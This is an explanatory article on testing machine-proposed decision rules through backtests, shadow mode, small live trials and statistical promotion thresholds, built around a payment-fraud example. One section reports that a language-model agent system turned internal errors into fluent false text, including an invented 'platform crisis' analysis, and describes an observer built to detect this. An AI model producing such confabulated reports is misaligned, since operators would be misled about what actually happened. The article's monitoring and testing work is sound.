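# Testing and approving decision rules proposed by machines: shadow mode, statistical promotion thresholds and human approval

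## What a machine-proposed decision rule is, and the stages it passes through

A decision rule is a fixed, written instruction that maps the facts of a case to an action, such as "block the order if it is over $500 and the account is under seven days old". Shops use such rules to stop payments, lenders use them to change credit limits, and public offices use them to tell a business which regulations apply to it. The ride-hailing company Uber keeps thousands of them in one rule engine, as its engineers wrote in *Project RADAR* (2022). People wrote these rules by hand for decades, but some systems now write their own, and someone has to decide what must happen before such a rule may affect real money.

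The proposer is the system that writes the rules. It may be a language model, a search program or a learning algorithm. The incumbent is the rule that currently controls live decisions. A candidate is a rule that the proposer has put forward but that doesn't control any decisions yet, and promotion gives it that control.

### Deciding, scoring and writing rules

A machine can decide each case itself, as when a language model reads the details of each payment afresh and answers "block" or "allow". It can also score each applicant or order and leave a person or a policy to turn the score into an action. Or it can write a rule once, which ordinary code then applies to every later case without calling the machine again.

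Lenders base most consumer credit decisions on scores. The 1996 Comptroller's Handbook booklet *Credit Card Lending*, guidance for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that "Scoring models do not make credit decisions"; a bank's managers make them by choosing the cutoff score above which an applicant gets a card. Some banks now decide every application by score alone. According to the OCC's current edition (2021), most large lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones, and send borderline cases to a human underwriter.

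*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) shows the practical difference between having a language model decide cases and having it write rules, using the assessment of company founders as its example. A model that judges founders one at a time needs a new call for each rule and founder, and it can answer the same question differently each time. If the model instead writes its rules as Python functions, it needs only one call per round of rule-writing, whether there are 1,000 founders or 100,000, and each rule always gives the same output for the same founder. For testing, this repeatability matters more than reducing the number of calls, because the rule that goes live is exactly the code that someone tested.

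Many working designs mix the three. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that calls a language model on every payment, while a separate deterministic program adds and removes the written rules the model uses. At eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (*Patching the Blind Spots*, 2026) left an existing fraud-scoring model unchanged and had language models write readable rules that raise or lower its scores. Switching the rules off restores the original scores exactly.

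### How a proposer writes a rule

Some systems propose rules by searching past data. Uber uses a pattern-mining algorithm, FP-Growth, to find combinations of facts that often occur together in fraudulent orders. Most of these patterns also match many legitimate trips, so a further step discards every pattern that is not precise enough.

A language model works from a description of the task as well as from data. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name, released in July 2026, which is a good example because every step is visible. The user supplies the description and some labelled examples, and the model writes a first set of rules. Ordinary code runs them, groups the mistakes by type and sends the model a sample with a request for patches. The model never sees a reserved set of examples, the held-out set. The tool keeps a patch only if it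 does not lower the overall score on that set or if it raises precision, the share of the rules' matches that are correct. When learning ends, only the rules run, without the model.

A person can read and change the rules the system proposes. One rule, for finding case numbers in court judgments, looks for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash, and two to four more digits; 86 per cent of its matches on the held-out set were right. Another rule, meant for quantities, kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers typed one sentence telling the system not to do that, and the score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. In the same round, a category that nobody had criticised lost 2.7 points. The drop may well be noise, since repeated runs varied by about 3 points, but it is a reason to treat an edited rule as a new candidate.

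The paper's most useful result concerns the held-out check, a deterministic test of the model's proposals. On items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, rules written in one go scored 74.2. Adding rounds of patching without the check lowered the score to 63.2, because the patches fitted the displayed mistakes and little else. With the check, patching raised the score to 83.5. These are single runs on text-labelling tasks with no money at stake, and Kovács and colleagues call them preliminary.

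*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) prompts a language model to write a clinical rule as a single Python function, with a comment on every branch explaining its medical rationale. The proposer does not have to be a leading model. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, learned rules for extracting values from notes that came within 1.6 points of rules written with the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1.

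Neatly written code can still give wrong decisions, though. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares decision models that language models wrote from Dutch legal texts with the 95 that a government portal uses. The two sets agreed on 51 to 53 per cent of outcomes on average, and even in the best runs only half of the generated models reached 90 per cent agreement. It is also unclear whether a language model proposes better rules than a pattern miner. Qu and colleagues argue that it can suggest kinds of fraud too rare for a miner to find in the data, but they did not compare the two and name this as the main gap in their work. They also found that the language model whose rules did best on eBay's data was among the worst on a public benchmark, so a proposer's reputation is weak evidence about the quality of any particular rule.

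### The stages from proposal to demotion

In its fullest form, the route from a proposed rule to a controlling one has eight stages, each with its own question.

1. Proposal: which rule might do better than the incumbent?
2. Backtest: would the candidate have done better on stored past cases?
3. Shadow mode: what would the candidate do with the cases arriving now, while the incumbent still decides them?
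4. Limited live trial: what happens when the candidate really decides a small, usually random, share of cases?
5. Approval: does an authorised person accept the rule and the evidence for it?
6. Promotion: has the candidate reached its promotion threshold, the evidence fixed in advance, so that it can take control?
7. Monitoring: does the promoted rule still perform as it did in testing?
8. Demotion: should the rule now lose control?

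The live trial is much older than machine-written rules. Consumer lenders call it champion/challenger testing. The champion is the current strategy, and the challengers are rival strategies, each applied to a share of the customers. FICO, the credit-scoring company, dates its TRIAD software for such tests to the mid-1980s in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*. FICO is writing about its own product, but Cohen's company history *Fair, Isaac and Company* also places the launch of an "adaptive control system", the trade's name for this kind of software, within two years of 1984.

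By 1996 the method was common enough for the regulator to teach it to bank examiners. The Comptroller's Handbook uses the example of automatic increases in credit limits. The champion, a 20 per cent increase each year, applies to 85 per cent of eligible accounts. Three challengers apply to 5 per cent each: a 15 per cent increase, a 25 per cent increase and no increase. If a challenger serves the bank's aims better, managers may replace the champion with it, and the examiner should make sure that they tested it adequately first. When a bank changes its criteria for granting credit, it may need up to 18 months to draw a valid conclusion, because borrowers can take that long to default.

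People devised those challengers a few at a time, but a machine can produce hundreds in an afternoon, which strains practices developed for testing three at a time.

Few systems go through all eight stages in order. FICO recommends a simulation on past data and then a live test on under 10 per cent of cases, with no shadow stage between them. The payment company Stripe lets fraud analysts backtest their blocking rules. Uber checks its mined rules against past data, has analysts review them, and sends the approved ones to the rule engine; its account of the process includes neither a shadow period nor a limited trial. The likely reason is speed, since the rules are short-lived and target attacks already under way, so losses continue during testing. Research systems tend to stop before deployment: Qu and colleagues only replayed their rules on seven months of stored eBay payments, and *SR-Fraud*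 leaves shadow evaluation to future work. Approval can also come earlier in the sequence. The Comptroller's Handbook calls for senior managers to approve any change that extends a significant amount of credit before it is implemented, which would put their approval before the live trial.

### A worked example: the payment-fraud rule

A shop, for example, might handle 100,000 payments a week. Its current rule blocks orders over $500 from accounts under 7 days old. A proposer has analyzed the shop's losses and produced a candidate rule that blocks orders from accounts under 2 days old whose delivery and billing addresses differ. Each fraud that gets through costs the shop $300, and each genuine sale that a rule blocks costs it $30 in lost margin.

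The two rules often agree. Both block a $700 order from a one-day-old account with differing addresses, and neither blocks a regular customer. The choice between them depends on the orders they treat differently. Only the candidate blocks an $80 order from a one-day-old account shipping to someone else's address, and only the incumbent blocks a $700 order from a five-day-old account with matching addresses.

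If the chance that an order is fraudulent is *p*, blocking it saves $300 × *p* on average and costs $30 × (1 − *p*). The saving is larger when *p* is above 30/330, or one in eleven, so a rule can be wrong about nine of every ten orders it blocks and still save money. But that only makes it better than no rule. To deserve promotion, the candidate must have a lower weekly cost than the incumbent, counting $300 for every fraud let through and $30 for every genuine sale blocked.

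### Five statistical terms

Suppose the shop has a fair way to tell which rule would have cost it less in each of ten weeks. Finding a fair way is a large part of the difficulty. If the candidate rule would have cost less in nine of the ten weeks, it could be better than the current rule, or the result could be due to chance.

The null hypothesis, which the test is meant to rule out, is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. If the two are exactly equal and the weekly results are independent, the candidate has an even chance of beating the incumbent each week.

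The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of those contain exactly nine wins and one contains ten, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. This differs from the chance that the candidate is no better, which also depends on how many poor rules the proposer produces for every good one, and the ten weeks of results don't show that.

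The false positive rate describes the promotion threshold, not any single result. If the shop decides beforehand to promote any candidate that wins at least nine weeks, a rule only as good as the incumbent will be promoted 1.1 per cent of the time. Fraud teams also say "false positive" when a rule stops an honest customer, but that is a different error, more clearly called a "wrongly blocked sale".

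Power is the probability that a candidate which really is better will pass. Say the candidate truly has the lower cost in four weeks out of five:

| Threshold for promotion | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 wins in 10 weeks | 5.5% | 68% |
| At least 9 wins in 10 weeks | 1.1% | 38% |
| At least 15 wins in 20 weeks | 2.1% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from eight wins to nine rejects more useless rules, but it also rejects most of the good ones. Only more data would let the test both reject more useless rules and accept more good ones than it does at eight wins. Counting weeks also treats nine small savings and one disaster the same as nine large savings and one small loss, so a real test would measure dollars.

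A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data. The candidate won 90 per cent of its ten weeks, but the 95 per cent interval for its long-run share of wins runs from about 55 per cent to almost 100. Intervals made this way contain the true value at least 95 times in 100. Small samples give wide intervals, so Kovács and colleagues rank their rules partly by the interval's lower limit. At the 95 per cent level, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 has a lower limit of only 34 per cent, so it ranks below a rule that was right 95 times out of 100, which has a lower limit of 89 per cent.

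In the eBay study, Qu and colleagues used real payments to test the effect of adding rules to a fraud model they had built for the experiment. The added rules caught an extra 2.26 per cent of all fraud with no loss of precision. Resampling the 66 days of the test gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.84 to 2.90 per cent. This is well above zero, so a lucky choice of test days is unlikely to explain the gain.

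## Shadow mode: running a rule on live cases without letting it act

The shop in the example still needs a fair way to tell which of its two rules would have cost less in a given week. Shadow mode runs the same orders through both rules, but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. Running the incumbent one week and the candidate the next would be unfair because fraud rises and falls on its own, so a quiet week would make whichever rule was in use look better than it is.

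Hospitals also use this method, calling it a "silent trial" or "silent deployment". *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) calls it "shadow inference". The model runs on live patient data without affecting clinical decisions, so that its builders can check that it works with the hospital's systems and collect comments on its use. But the terms aren't used consistently. *Safe Rollout*, GitHub's advice on automated workflows, uses "staged" for a mode that shows what a workflow would do, and "shadow evaluation" for one that lets the workflow make real changes to a test copy. Anyone told that a system passed a shadow test should therefore ask what it could change while it ran.

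### From one order to one row in the log

Take the $80 order from a one-day-old account that ships to someone else's address.

1. The order arrives, and the shop's software collects the facts that either rule needs: the amount, the age of the account and the two addresses.
2. The incumbent evaluates them. The order is under $500, so the answer is "allow".
3. The candidate evaluates the same facts. The account is under two days old and the addresses differ, so the answer is "block".
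4. The software returns "allow" to the checkout, and the sale goes through. The candidate's answer never reaches the checkout.
5. The software writes one row to a log: the time, the facts as they stood, the version of each rule and both answers.
6. When the shop learns whether the order was fraudulent, perhaps weeks later, it adds the outcome to the row.

ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* describes a rule engine that works this way. Every incoming event goes to the live rules and to any rules in shadow, the caller receives only the live result, and the shadow result goes into a separate table. The operator doesn't have to divide the traffic or set up a second service. If the operator then promotes the candidate, a single operation copies the shadow version into the live rules and clears the shadow entry, so nobody has to retype the rule, and what takes control is what ran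 in shadow.

The candidate has to stay frozen while its results are being logged. If someone changes the age limit from two days to three on Wednesday, the weekly total combines results from two different rules. For this reason, ezrules clears the accumulated results whenever an operator deploys a new version. The freeze has to cover anything the rule looks up, such as a list of risky postcodes or a score from another model. The proposer can keep learning in the meantime, but whatever it writes next is a new candidate and needs its own run.

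The candidate must also have no side effects. It mustn't stop a payment or email the customer, and it mustn't change data that live rules use, which is easier to overlook. Suppose one of the shop's live rules reads a counter of past blocks on each account. If the candidate adds its hypothetical blocks to that counter, it starts to change real decisions, and the comparison no longer shows how the incumbent performs on its own.

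A crash in the candidate mustn't affect the checkout either. ezrules discards the error, so the live decision goes ahead and the failed case leaves no row in the shadow table. That protects customers but can bias the record. A gift card sent by email has no delivery address, so a candidate that crashes on missing addresses would silently drop every such order from the comparison, and those orders may be fraudulent more often than most. The developers suggest comparing the number of shadow results with the number of events. In the shop's case, 100,000 orders should produce 100,000 rows.

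Finally, the software has to log the answers and the facts when it makes the decision, because the facts can change afterwards. If a customer corrects a billing address and the database keeps only the new one, a candidate that would have blocked the order in March could allow it when rerun in April. GitHub tells its users to store what a workflow predicted at decision time rather than reconstruct it from logs. It also tells them to record who or what made each later correction, because not every correction is good evidence of the truth. Similarly, if the shop labels an order fraudulent merely because the incumbent blocked it, it will be grading the candidate on its agreement with the incumbent.

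### The 1,000 orders on which the rules differ

One week of shadow running divides the shop's 100,000 orders like this:

| | Incumbent allows | Incumbent blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate allows** | 98,400 | 400 |
| **Candidate blocks** | 600 | 600 |

The rules give the same answer on 99,000 orders, so those orders cost the shop the same under either rule, even if the amount is large. A fraud that both rules allow loses $300 whichever is in control, and a genuine sale that both block loses $30. When the shop subtracts one rule's weekly cost from the other's, these losses cancel, and any difference comes from the 1,000 orders on which the rules disagree.

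Let *c* be the number of frauds among the 600 orders that only the candidate blocks, and *i* the number among the 400 that only the incumbent blocks. On the 1,000 disputed orders,

- the incumbent costs $300 × *c* + $30 × (400 − *i*);
- the candidate costs $300 × *i* + $30 × (600 − *c*).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the candidate's weekly saving:

$330 × (*c* − *i*) − $6,000.

The $6,000 comes from the candidate's 200 extra blocks, at $30 each. Since 6,000/330 is about 18.2, the candidate is the better rule for that week if its 600 orders contain at least 19 more frauds than the incumbent's 400. If both groups had the same share of fraud, the candidate would be better only if that share were above the break-even point of one in eleven.

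Even before any outcomes come in, the table limits how much the shop could gain or lose by switching rules. At best, all 600 of the candidate's orders are fraudulent and all 400 of the incumbent's are genuine, and the candidate saves $192,000 a week. At worst, all 600 are genuine and all 400 are fraudulent, and the candidate adds $138,000 to the shop's costs. That range is far too wide to choose between the rules, but if they had disagreed on only ten orders, the shop could reasonably have decided not to investigate further.

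Two simpler summaries of the same week would mislead. One is the rate of agreement, which is 99 per cent even though both rules block only 600 of the 1,600 orders that at least one of them blocks. The other is a comparison of totals. The ezrules statistics show how often each outcome occurs under the shadow rule and under the live ones. For the shop, that would be 1,200 blocks against 1,000, a difference of only 200, although 1,000 orders would get a different answer. The shop therefore needs to match the answers order by order, which it can do only if the log contains both.

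Checking only the disagreements also reduces the work, since the shop has to check 1,000 orders a week instead of 100,000. It will eventually learn how the 600 turned out because the incumbent let them through. The 400 never became sales, so the shop can't learn their outcomes unless it lets some of them through.

Cancelling the orders on which the two rules agree assumes that an order's cost depends only on the decision on that order. If a fraudster whom the candidate blocks on Monday would return on Tuesday with a larger order, the two rules would receive different orders on Tuesday, and the shadow log records only those that arrived under the incumbent. Fraud among the 98,400 agreed orders can't help in choosing between these two rules, but it shows what a third rule might catch.

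### Backtests, paper trading and live trials

A backtest takes minutes instead of weeks, and the outcomes of its stored cases are usually known already, but the cases are old. The ezrules developers note that in live traffic a field may arrive as text instead of a number, or a new product may bring in a pattern of orders that the stored period doesn't contain. They recommend backtesting first to discard poor ideas and set thresholds, then running the surviving rule in shadow mode.

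Stored data can also contain information recorded after the date of the prediction being tested, a problem known as leakage. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model predicts which tenants facing eviction will use homelessness services, such as shelters, within 12 months. In early tests, one of the strongest predictors was whether a tenant's age was a real entry or a value that software had filled in. The county updated ages in place, so a tenant might have a real age on file only because a social service had recorded it after the prediction date. The backtest was therefore using records of later visits to predict those same visits.

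An analyst can remove such a leak, as Vajiac and colleagues did, but only after noticing it. Shadow mode prevents the leak because the software records the prediction before the visit. This protection is lost if someone reconstructs the candidate rule's predictions afterwards from the updated files.

Paper trading is shadow mode for financial markets. A trading rule reads live prices and records the orders it would have placed, without sending them to an exchange. Testers then have to assume a price for each imaginary trade. If sellers are offering only 500 shares at $20.00, a rule that "buys" 10,000 at that price records a purchase nobody could have made. Testers of a payment rule can log its decisions without such an assumption, but they still have to assume what the customer would have done next.

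In a limited live trial, the candidate acts, so the shop sees the actual consequences, but a bad rule does real damage. If the candidate decided 5 per cent of the shop's orders, the share each challenger receives in the Comptroller's Handbook example, it would control about 50 of the week's 1,000 disagreements. Shadow mode records all 1,000 and puts no sale at risk. It can also run many candidates on the same orders at once, whereas a live trial has to divide the customers among them. This is useful when a proposer writes hundreds of rules, although the best-looking rule may simply have been lucky.

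### Whether the backtest figure holds up

After removing the leak, Vajiac and colleagues ran their model in shadow mode alongside the county's existing rental-assistance programme, which takes applicants first come, first served. On 1 September 2022 the model, trained on the data available at that date, listed the 100 tenants at highest risk, about as many people as the county can help in a month. Nobody received or lost assistance because of the list. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services.

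In the backtests, comparable lists had contained about 20 such people on average, and choosing tenants at random would have found about two. The shadow list's 22 is close to the backtest average, which is good evidence that no serious leak remained. But this was one list of 100 people, and the 95 per cent interval around 22 per cent runs from about 14 to 31 per cent. That interval includes the 15 in 100 found in the backtests by ranking tenants by how recently they had last used homelessness services. The shadow run therefore supports the claim that the model is far better than chance, but provides little evidence that it is better than this one-line rule, which anyone can read. Using the simple rule to draw up a second shadow list on the same day would allow a much sharper test, because outcomes could be compared for the people who appear on only one list.

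The result also depends on whom the county was already helping. Twelve of the 100 received rental assistance through the ordinary process, and four of those 12 later used homelessness services anyway. Another 17 used the services after neither applying for assistance nor receiving it, and the county could have used the list to find them. The eight who received assistance and did not use the services are harder to interpret, because the model may have been wrong about them or the assistance may have worked. Vajiac and colleagues therefore treat 22 as a lower bound on the number who would have needed the services without assistance, provided that assistance is effective. If it worked for all eight, that number was 30.

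These numbers are not enough to judge whether the assistance works. A third of the 12 people who received it later used homelessness services, compared with a fifth of the others on the list (18 of 88), but 12 people are too few for a comparison, and those who apply may already be in worse trouble. The researchers were planning a randomised trial to measure the effect of the assistance. Shadow mode can also be slow. The outcome in this run was defined over 12 months, so scoring one list took a year.

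The backtest figures held up less well at Stanford's hospitals. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary tests. When a clinician signed an order for a blood test, the hospital's record system triggered the relevant model, but no one saw the prediction. The software saved each prediction with its inputs and the time, and a second program added the laboratory result once it was available. The trial ran from 11 January to 15 February 2023, and the largest group of tests covered almost 19,000 patients.

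The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal result a higher risk than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. All twelve models scored lower in the silent trial than on stored data:

| Test result predicted | Stored data | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium (smallest fall) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
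| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium (largest fall) | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The average fall was just under five points. The fall for calcium is well within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all twelve scores fell. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients and practice may have changed since the stored data, which ended in 2021. They also suspect the data supply, because the models were trained on a research copy of the records, several processing steps away from the live database. Some facts that seemed available in the copy may not have been there when the clinician signed the order. The trial can't separate these causes. The researchers name no score at which they would have rejected a model, so none formally failed. They advise basing the final decision to deploy on the silent-trial figures, not the earlier ones. For the potassium model, that would mean deciding whether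 0.60 is good enough.

A written rule can have the same problem with its data. The shop's candidate rule checks whether two addresses differ. If the archive stores addresses in a standardized format, the rule can give a different result there than at the checkout, where one customer types "Street" and another "St".

### Faults that appear only in live running

A rule can also pass an isolated test and then go wrong because of timing or its surroundings. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured how often a shadow stage catches faults that a sandbox (a test in a closed environment) has missed. They planted faults in new versions of a simulated robot arm's three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. The new versions went through a sandbox and then a shadow stage, where the old and new versions received the same inputs but only the old one moved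 the arm.

The sandbox accounted for 60 per cent of all detections and the shadow stage for the other 40. The sandbox found 24 cases per run in which a new version drifted towards the limits of its permitted behaviour, and the shadow stage found 17 more. Only the shadow stage caught the eight cases per run in which a version kept retrying a failed movement, because the retries depended on live timing. One faulty version can set off several detections, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't mean that two in five faulty versions got past the sandbox.

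Qin and colleagues also estimated that without the shadow stage, the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour would rise from zero to 6.2 per cent, while the share of tasks completed would barely change, from 67.7 to 67.2 per cent. Someone who looked only at the completion rate would miss the benefit of the shadow stage. The researchers calculated these figures mostly from recorded runs instead of repeating the experiment, and the whole study took place in simulation with faults they designed. It shows that a shadow stage can catch unsafe versions that a sandbox misses, but the share of such versions could be quite different for a payment rule.

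*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow run on a working system of language-model agents that write daily digests and analyses. The system sometimes turns an internal error into fluent, false text. In one case, it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" from captured error pages. Wu, an independent researcher who operates the system, built an observer that applies five fixed rules to detect such text and uses a language model to judge whatever the rules flag. In shadow mode, the observer's findings appeared in a separate part of the daily report and did not affect quality scores or alerts.

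In the first run, a rule that looks for repeated filler text raised a false alarm because it mistook the star ratings that about ten sources repeat in every entry for filler. It would have made the same mistake every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, before the formal shadow window opened. The corrected version ran for the 26 days from 30 June to 25 July 2026 and raised no alarms.

Wu wrote down the conditions for promotion before reading the shadow data. The observer must have no recurring false alarms left to fix, use almost no resources on quiet days, and either have caught one real failure or have raised no alarms during the shadow period. It met the third condition by raising no alarms. It again raised none in the 12 recorded days after promotion, and Wu reports its precision as undefined (zero divided by zero) rather than claiming it made no mistakes.

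That is the right way to report the result, but it also shows a weakness in the promotion threshold. When nothing goes wrong, a good detector and one that can't detect anything both raise no alarms. In tests on stored examples, the observer's fixed rules caught all six failures of the kinds they were designed for and none of the four failures of other kinds. The 26 days showed that the observer wouldn't flood its operator with false alarms, but they gave no evidence that it would catch a real failure. The shop would have the same problem if its two rules never disagreed for a month.

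The more instructive faults were in the machinery around the test. Preparing to promote the observer revealed that its own test suite had been adding about three invented failures a day to the live history file for some two months. The switch meant to take the observer out of shadow mode wasn't connected to anything, so it would have stayed in shadow while its operator believed it was in control. On the first day after promotion, the daily report wrongly stated that the observer's findings affected the quality scores. The software added the findings only after it had prepared the request for a score. This evidence comes from one small system, whose operator built, judged and wrote up the observer with an AI assistant's help. Still, in any shadow run, someone should check that test data stays out of the log and that the switch works before relying on either.

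### What engineers use it for

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep machine-learning models running in companies. Ten described releasing models in stages, usually one to four, with names that varied by firm. An engineer in cybersecurity runs new ideas in shadow beside the live model to see what difference they would make. A manager in advertising uses the shadow stage to eliminate ideas that would fail later, which is useful when a full staged release can take months. An engineer at a financial technology firm uses shadow results to convince product managers and analysts that a change is worth making.

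Someone who runs a shadow test to persuade colleagues has a reason to stop when the figures look good and to keep going when they don't. Conditions fixed in advance, like Wu's, remove that choice. The interviews can't show how common either practice is, because the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and open calls.

The engineers didn't treat the shadow stage as sufficient by itself and followed it with a release to a small share of real users. One engineer at a large cloud-computing company said the early stages don't give a good sample of how a model will behave in production. Shankar and colleagues add that shadow mode can't evaluate a model at all for some products. A recommender system learns from what people click on, and people can't click on recommendations they aren't shown.

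## What shadow records cannot show, and how a small live trial fills the gap

A shadow log records the outcome of the action someone took, but not what would have happened under the alternative. For example, it cannot show whether users would have clicked on recommendations they never saw. The silent trial at Stanford's hospitals avoided this problem because the laboratory ran every test regardless of what the model predicted.

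Shadow records can fail to show how a candidate rule would perform for three reasons. The incumbent rule may have blocked an order, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. A customer might have reacted to something the candidate would have done. In a financial market, the candidate's purchases, if real, might have changed the prices recorded for them. A small live trial deals well with the first problem, partly with the second and hardly at all with the third.

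### Orders that the incumbent blocked

Some weeks after its shadow run, the shop learns the outcomes of the 600 orders that only the candidate would have blocked. Ninety were fraudulent. Blocking all 600 would have saved 90 × $300 = $27,000 and lost 510 × $30 = $15,300 in genuine sales, a net gain of $11,700 for the week.

The 400 orders that only the incumbent blocks have no outcomes. Allowing them pays only if the share of fraud among them is below the break-even point of 1 in 11 (9.1 per cent). The shadow log contains nothing about that share, which leaves the candidate's total value anywhere between a gain of $23,700 a week and a loss of $108,300:

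| Frauds among the 400 | Value of allowing the 400 | Candidate's total weekly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,000 | $23,700 |
| 20 (5%) | $5,400 | $17,100 |
| 36 (9%) | $120 | $11,820 |
| 72 (18%) | −$11,760 | −$60 |
| 400 (100%) | −$120,000 | −$108,300 |

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if the judge releases him.

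D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company on automating very small loans. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could use the repayment record to check who was right. It had no such record when the system would have granted a loan that the officer had refused. A lender or a shop can therefore use its own logs to check a rule where it is stricter than past decisions, but not where it is more lenient. The shop's candidate rule is stricter on 600 orders and more lenient on 400, so the shop cannot use its logs to check the rule on those 400.

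D'Amour calls the cases that only the new system would accept an "ambiguous set". The system's value is lowest if all of these cases would turn out badly and highest if all would turn out well. The difference is the number of cases times the combined cost of the two kinds of error. For the shop, that is 400 × ($300 + $30) = $132,000, the full range of the table. More weeks of shadow running won't narrow this range, because each week adds about 400 blocked orders with no outcome.

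The shop could avoid the question by adopting a third rule, which blocks an order if either of the other two would. This rule is never more lenient than the incumbent, so the log has every outcome needed to evaluate it, and the gain for the week would have been $11,700. The shop would give up only the genuine sales among the 400, worth at most $12,000 a week, so a live trial of those orders can be worth no more than that.

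A team can estimate the missing outcomes of blocked orders from allowed orders that are very similar. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator for logs from deterministic rules, which relies on cases just either side of a cutoff, where the rule takes different actions. If the incumbent rule allows a $495 order from a five-day-old account but blocks a $505 one, the outcome of the first is fair evidence about the second but poor evidence about a $2,000 order. When people made the past decisions, even very similar cases can be misleading, because a judge or loan officer may have acted on something that nobody wrote down.

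For human decisions, Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses lenient judges' cases to supply outcomes that strict judges' cases lack. The method needs several decision-makers with comparable cases. The shop has a single rule that treats identical orders identically, so it has no outcomes from a more lenient decision-maker.

Missing outcomes also affect what a proposer learns. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat points out that a model trained on the payments its predecessor allowed will concentrate on whatever fraud the predecessor missed. The error can grow with each round of training. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme case in which every borrower repays, but the lender begins with a slight preference for a trait that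 only one in ten of them has. The lender lends only to that tenth, sees them all repay, and retrains only on those loans. Retraining pushes the preference to the highest value the model allows, whereas data on everyone would have removed it. A proposer with no outcomes for large orders from new accounts cannot discover that the incumbent is too strict with them.

### Releasing one blocked order in twenty

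The shop can get the missing outcomes by letting a few of the 400 orders through. When an order arrives that only the incumbent would block, the software releases it with a probability of 5 per cent. About 20 orders a week go through, and each represents 20 of the 400.

After ten weeks the shop has released 200 orders. Once the outcomes are in, 10 of them (5 per cent) prove fraudulent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. If 5 per cent is right, the weekly 400 orders include 20 frauds, and allowing all 400 is worth $5,400. Adding the $11,700 from the extra blocks, the shop would save $17,100 a week with the candidate.

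The top of the interval is just below the break-even share of 9.1 per cent. An eleventh fraud would have raised it to 9.6 per cent, so the case for allowing these orders is weak. The case for the candidate as a whole is much stronger. Because of its extra blocks, it saves money overall unless about 18 per cent of the 400 orders are fraudulent, which is twice the top of the interval. This assumes that the $11,700 is typical, which the shop can check against the later weeks' logs.

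The ten frauds cost the shop $3,000, but the 190 genuine sales earned it $5,700, so the trial left it $2,700 better off than blocking all 200 orders would have. The shop couldn't have counted on that gain. If half the released orders had been fraudulent, it would have lost a net $27,000. But it knew beforehand that it could lose at most about $6,000 a week, if every released order were fraudulent. If the shop changes nothing until the trial is over, it also forgoes $11,700 a week from the candidate's extra blocks. Over ten weeks that comes to $117,000, far more than the released frauds cost.

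*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes the same trade-off at Meta, where releasing blocked payments to measure wrongful blocks lets bad activity into the system. Sending blocked payments to human reviewers avoids this but takes staff time, and the reviewers' verdicts are very noisy. Tocker instead estimates fraud among the blocked payments statistically and reports acceptable errors in several uses. A shop would still have to release some of its own blocked orders to check whether the errors were acceptable for them.

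The orders have to be released at random. If an analyst picks the 20 orders, she will probably pick the ones that look safest, and the trial will understate the fraud in the rest. The warehouse staff shouldn't know which orders are in the trial, or they may cancel some. The software should also draw once per account instead of once per attempt. If it draws again on every attempt, a fraudster who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one order through.

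Random selection can still give some cases a higher chance than others. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests giving priority to payments where a mistake would cost little or the model is unsure. Insurers usually investigate only the most suspicious claims, which can give them a false picture of what fraud looks like. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that they select claims at random, with a higher probability for the more suspicious ones. Both schemes yield more information per case, provided the software records the probability it used.

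### The inverse-propensity estimator

The shop's calculation, in which each released order stands for 20, is an instance of a general formula. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one rule would do from records made under another, and its basic tool is the inverse-propensity estimator. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson's work of 1952. For *n* logged cases, the estimated average value of the candidate is

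(1/*n*) × Σ *r* × [π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the facts of a case, *a* is the action the live system took and *r* is the result in dollars. The propensity, μ(*a* | *x*), is the live system's probability of choosing that action, and π(*a* | *x*) is the candidate's. For a fixed rule, π is either 1 or 0, so the formula drops every case where the live action differs from the candidate's and divides each remaining result by its propensity.

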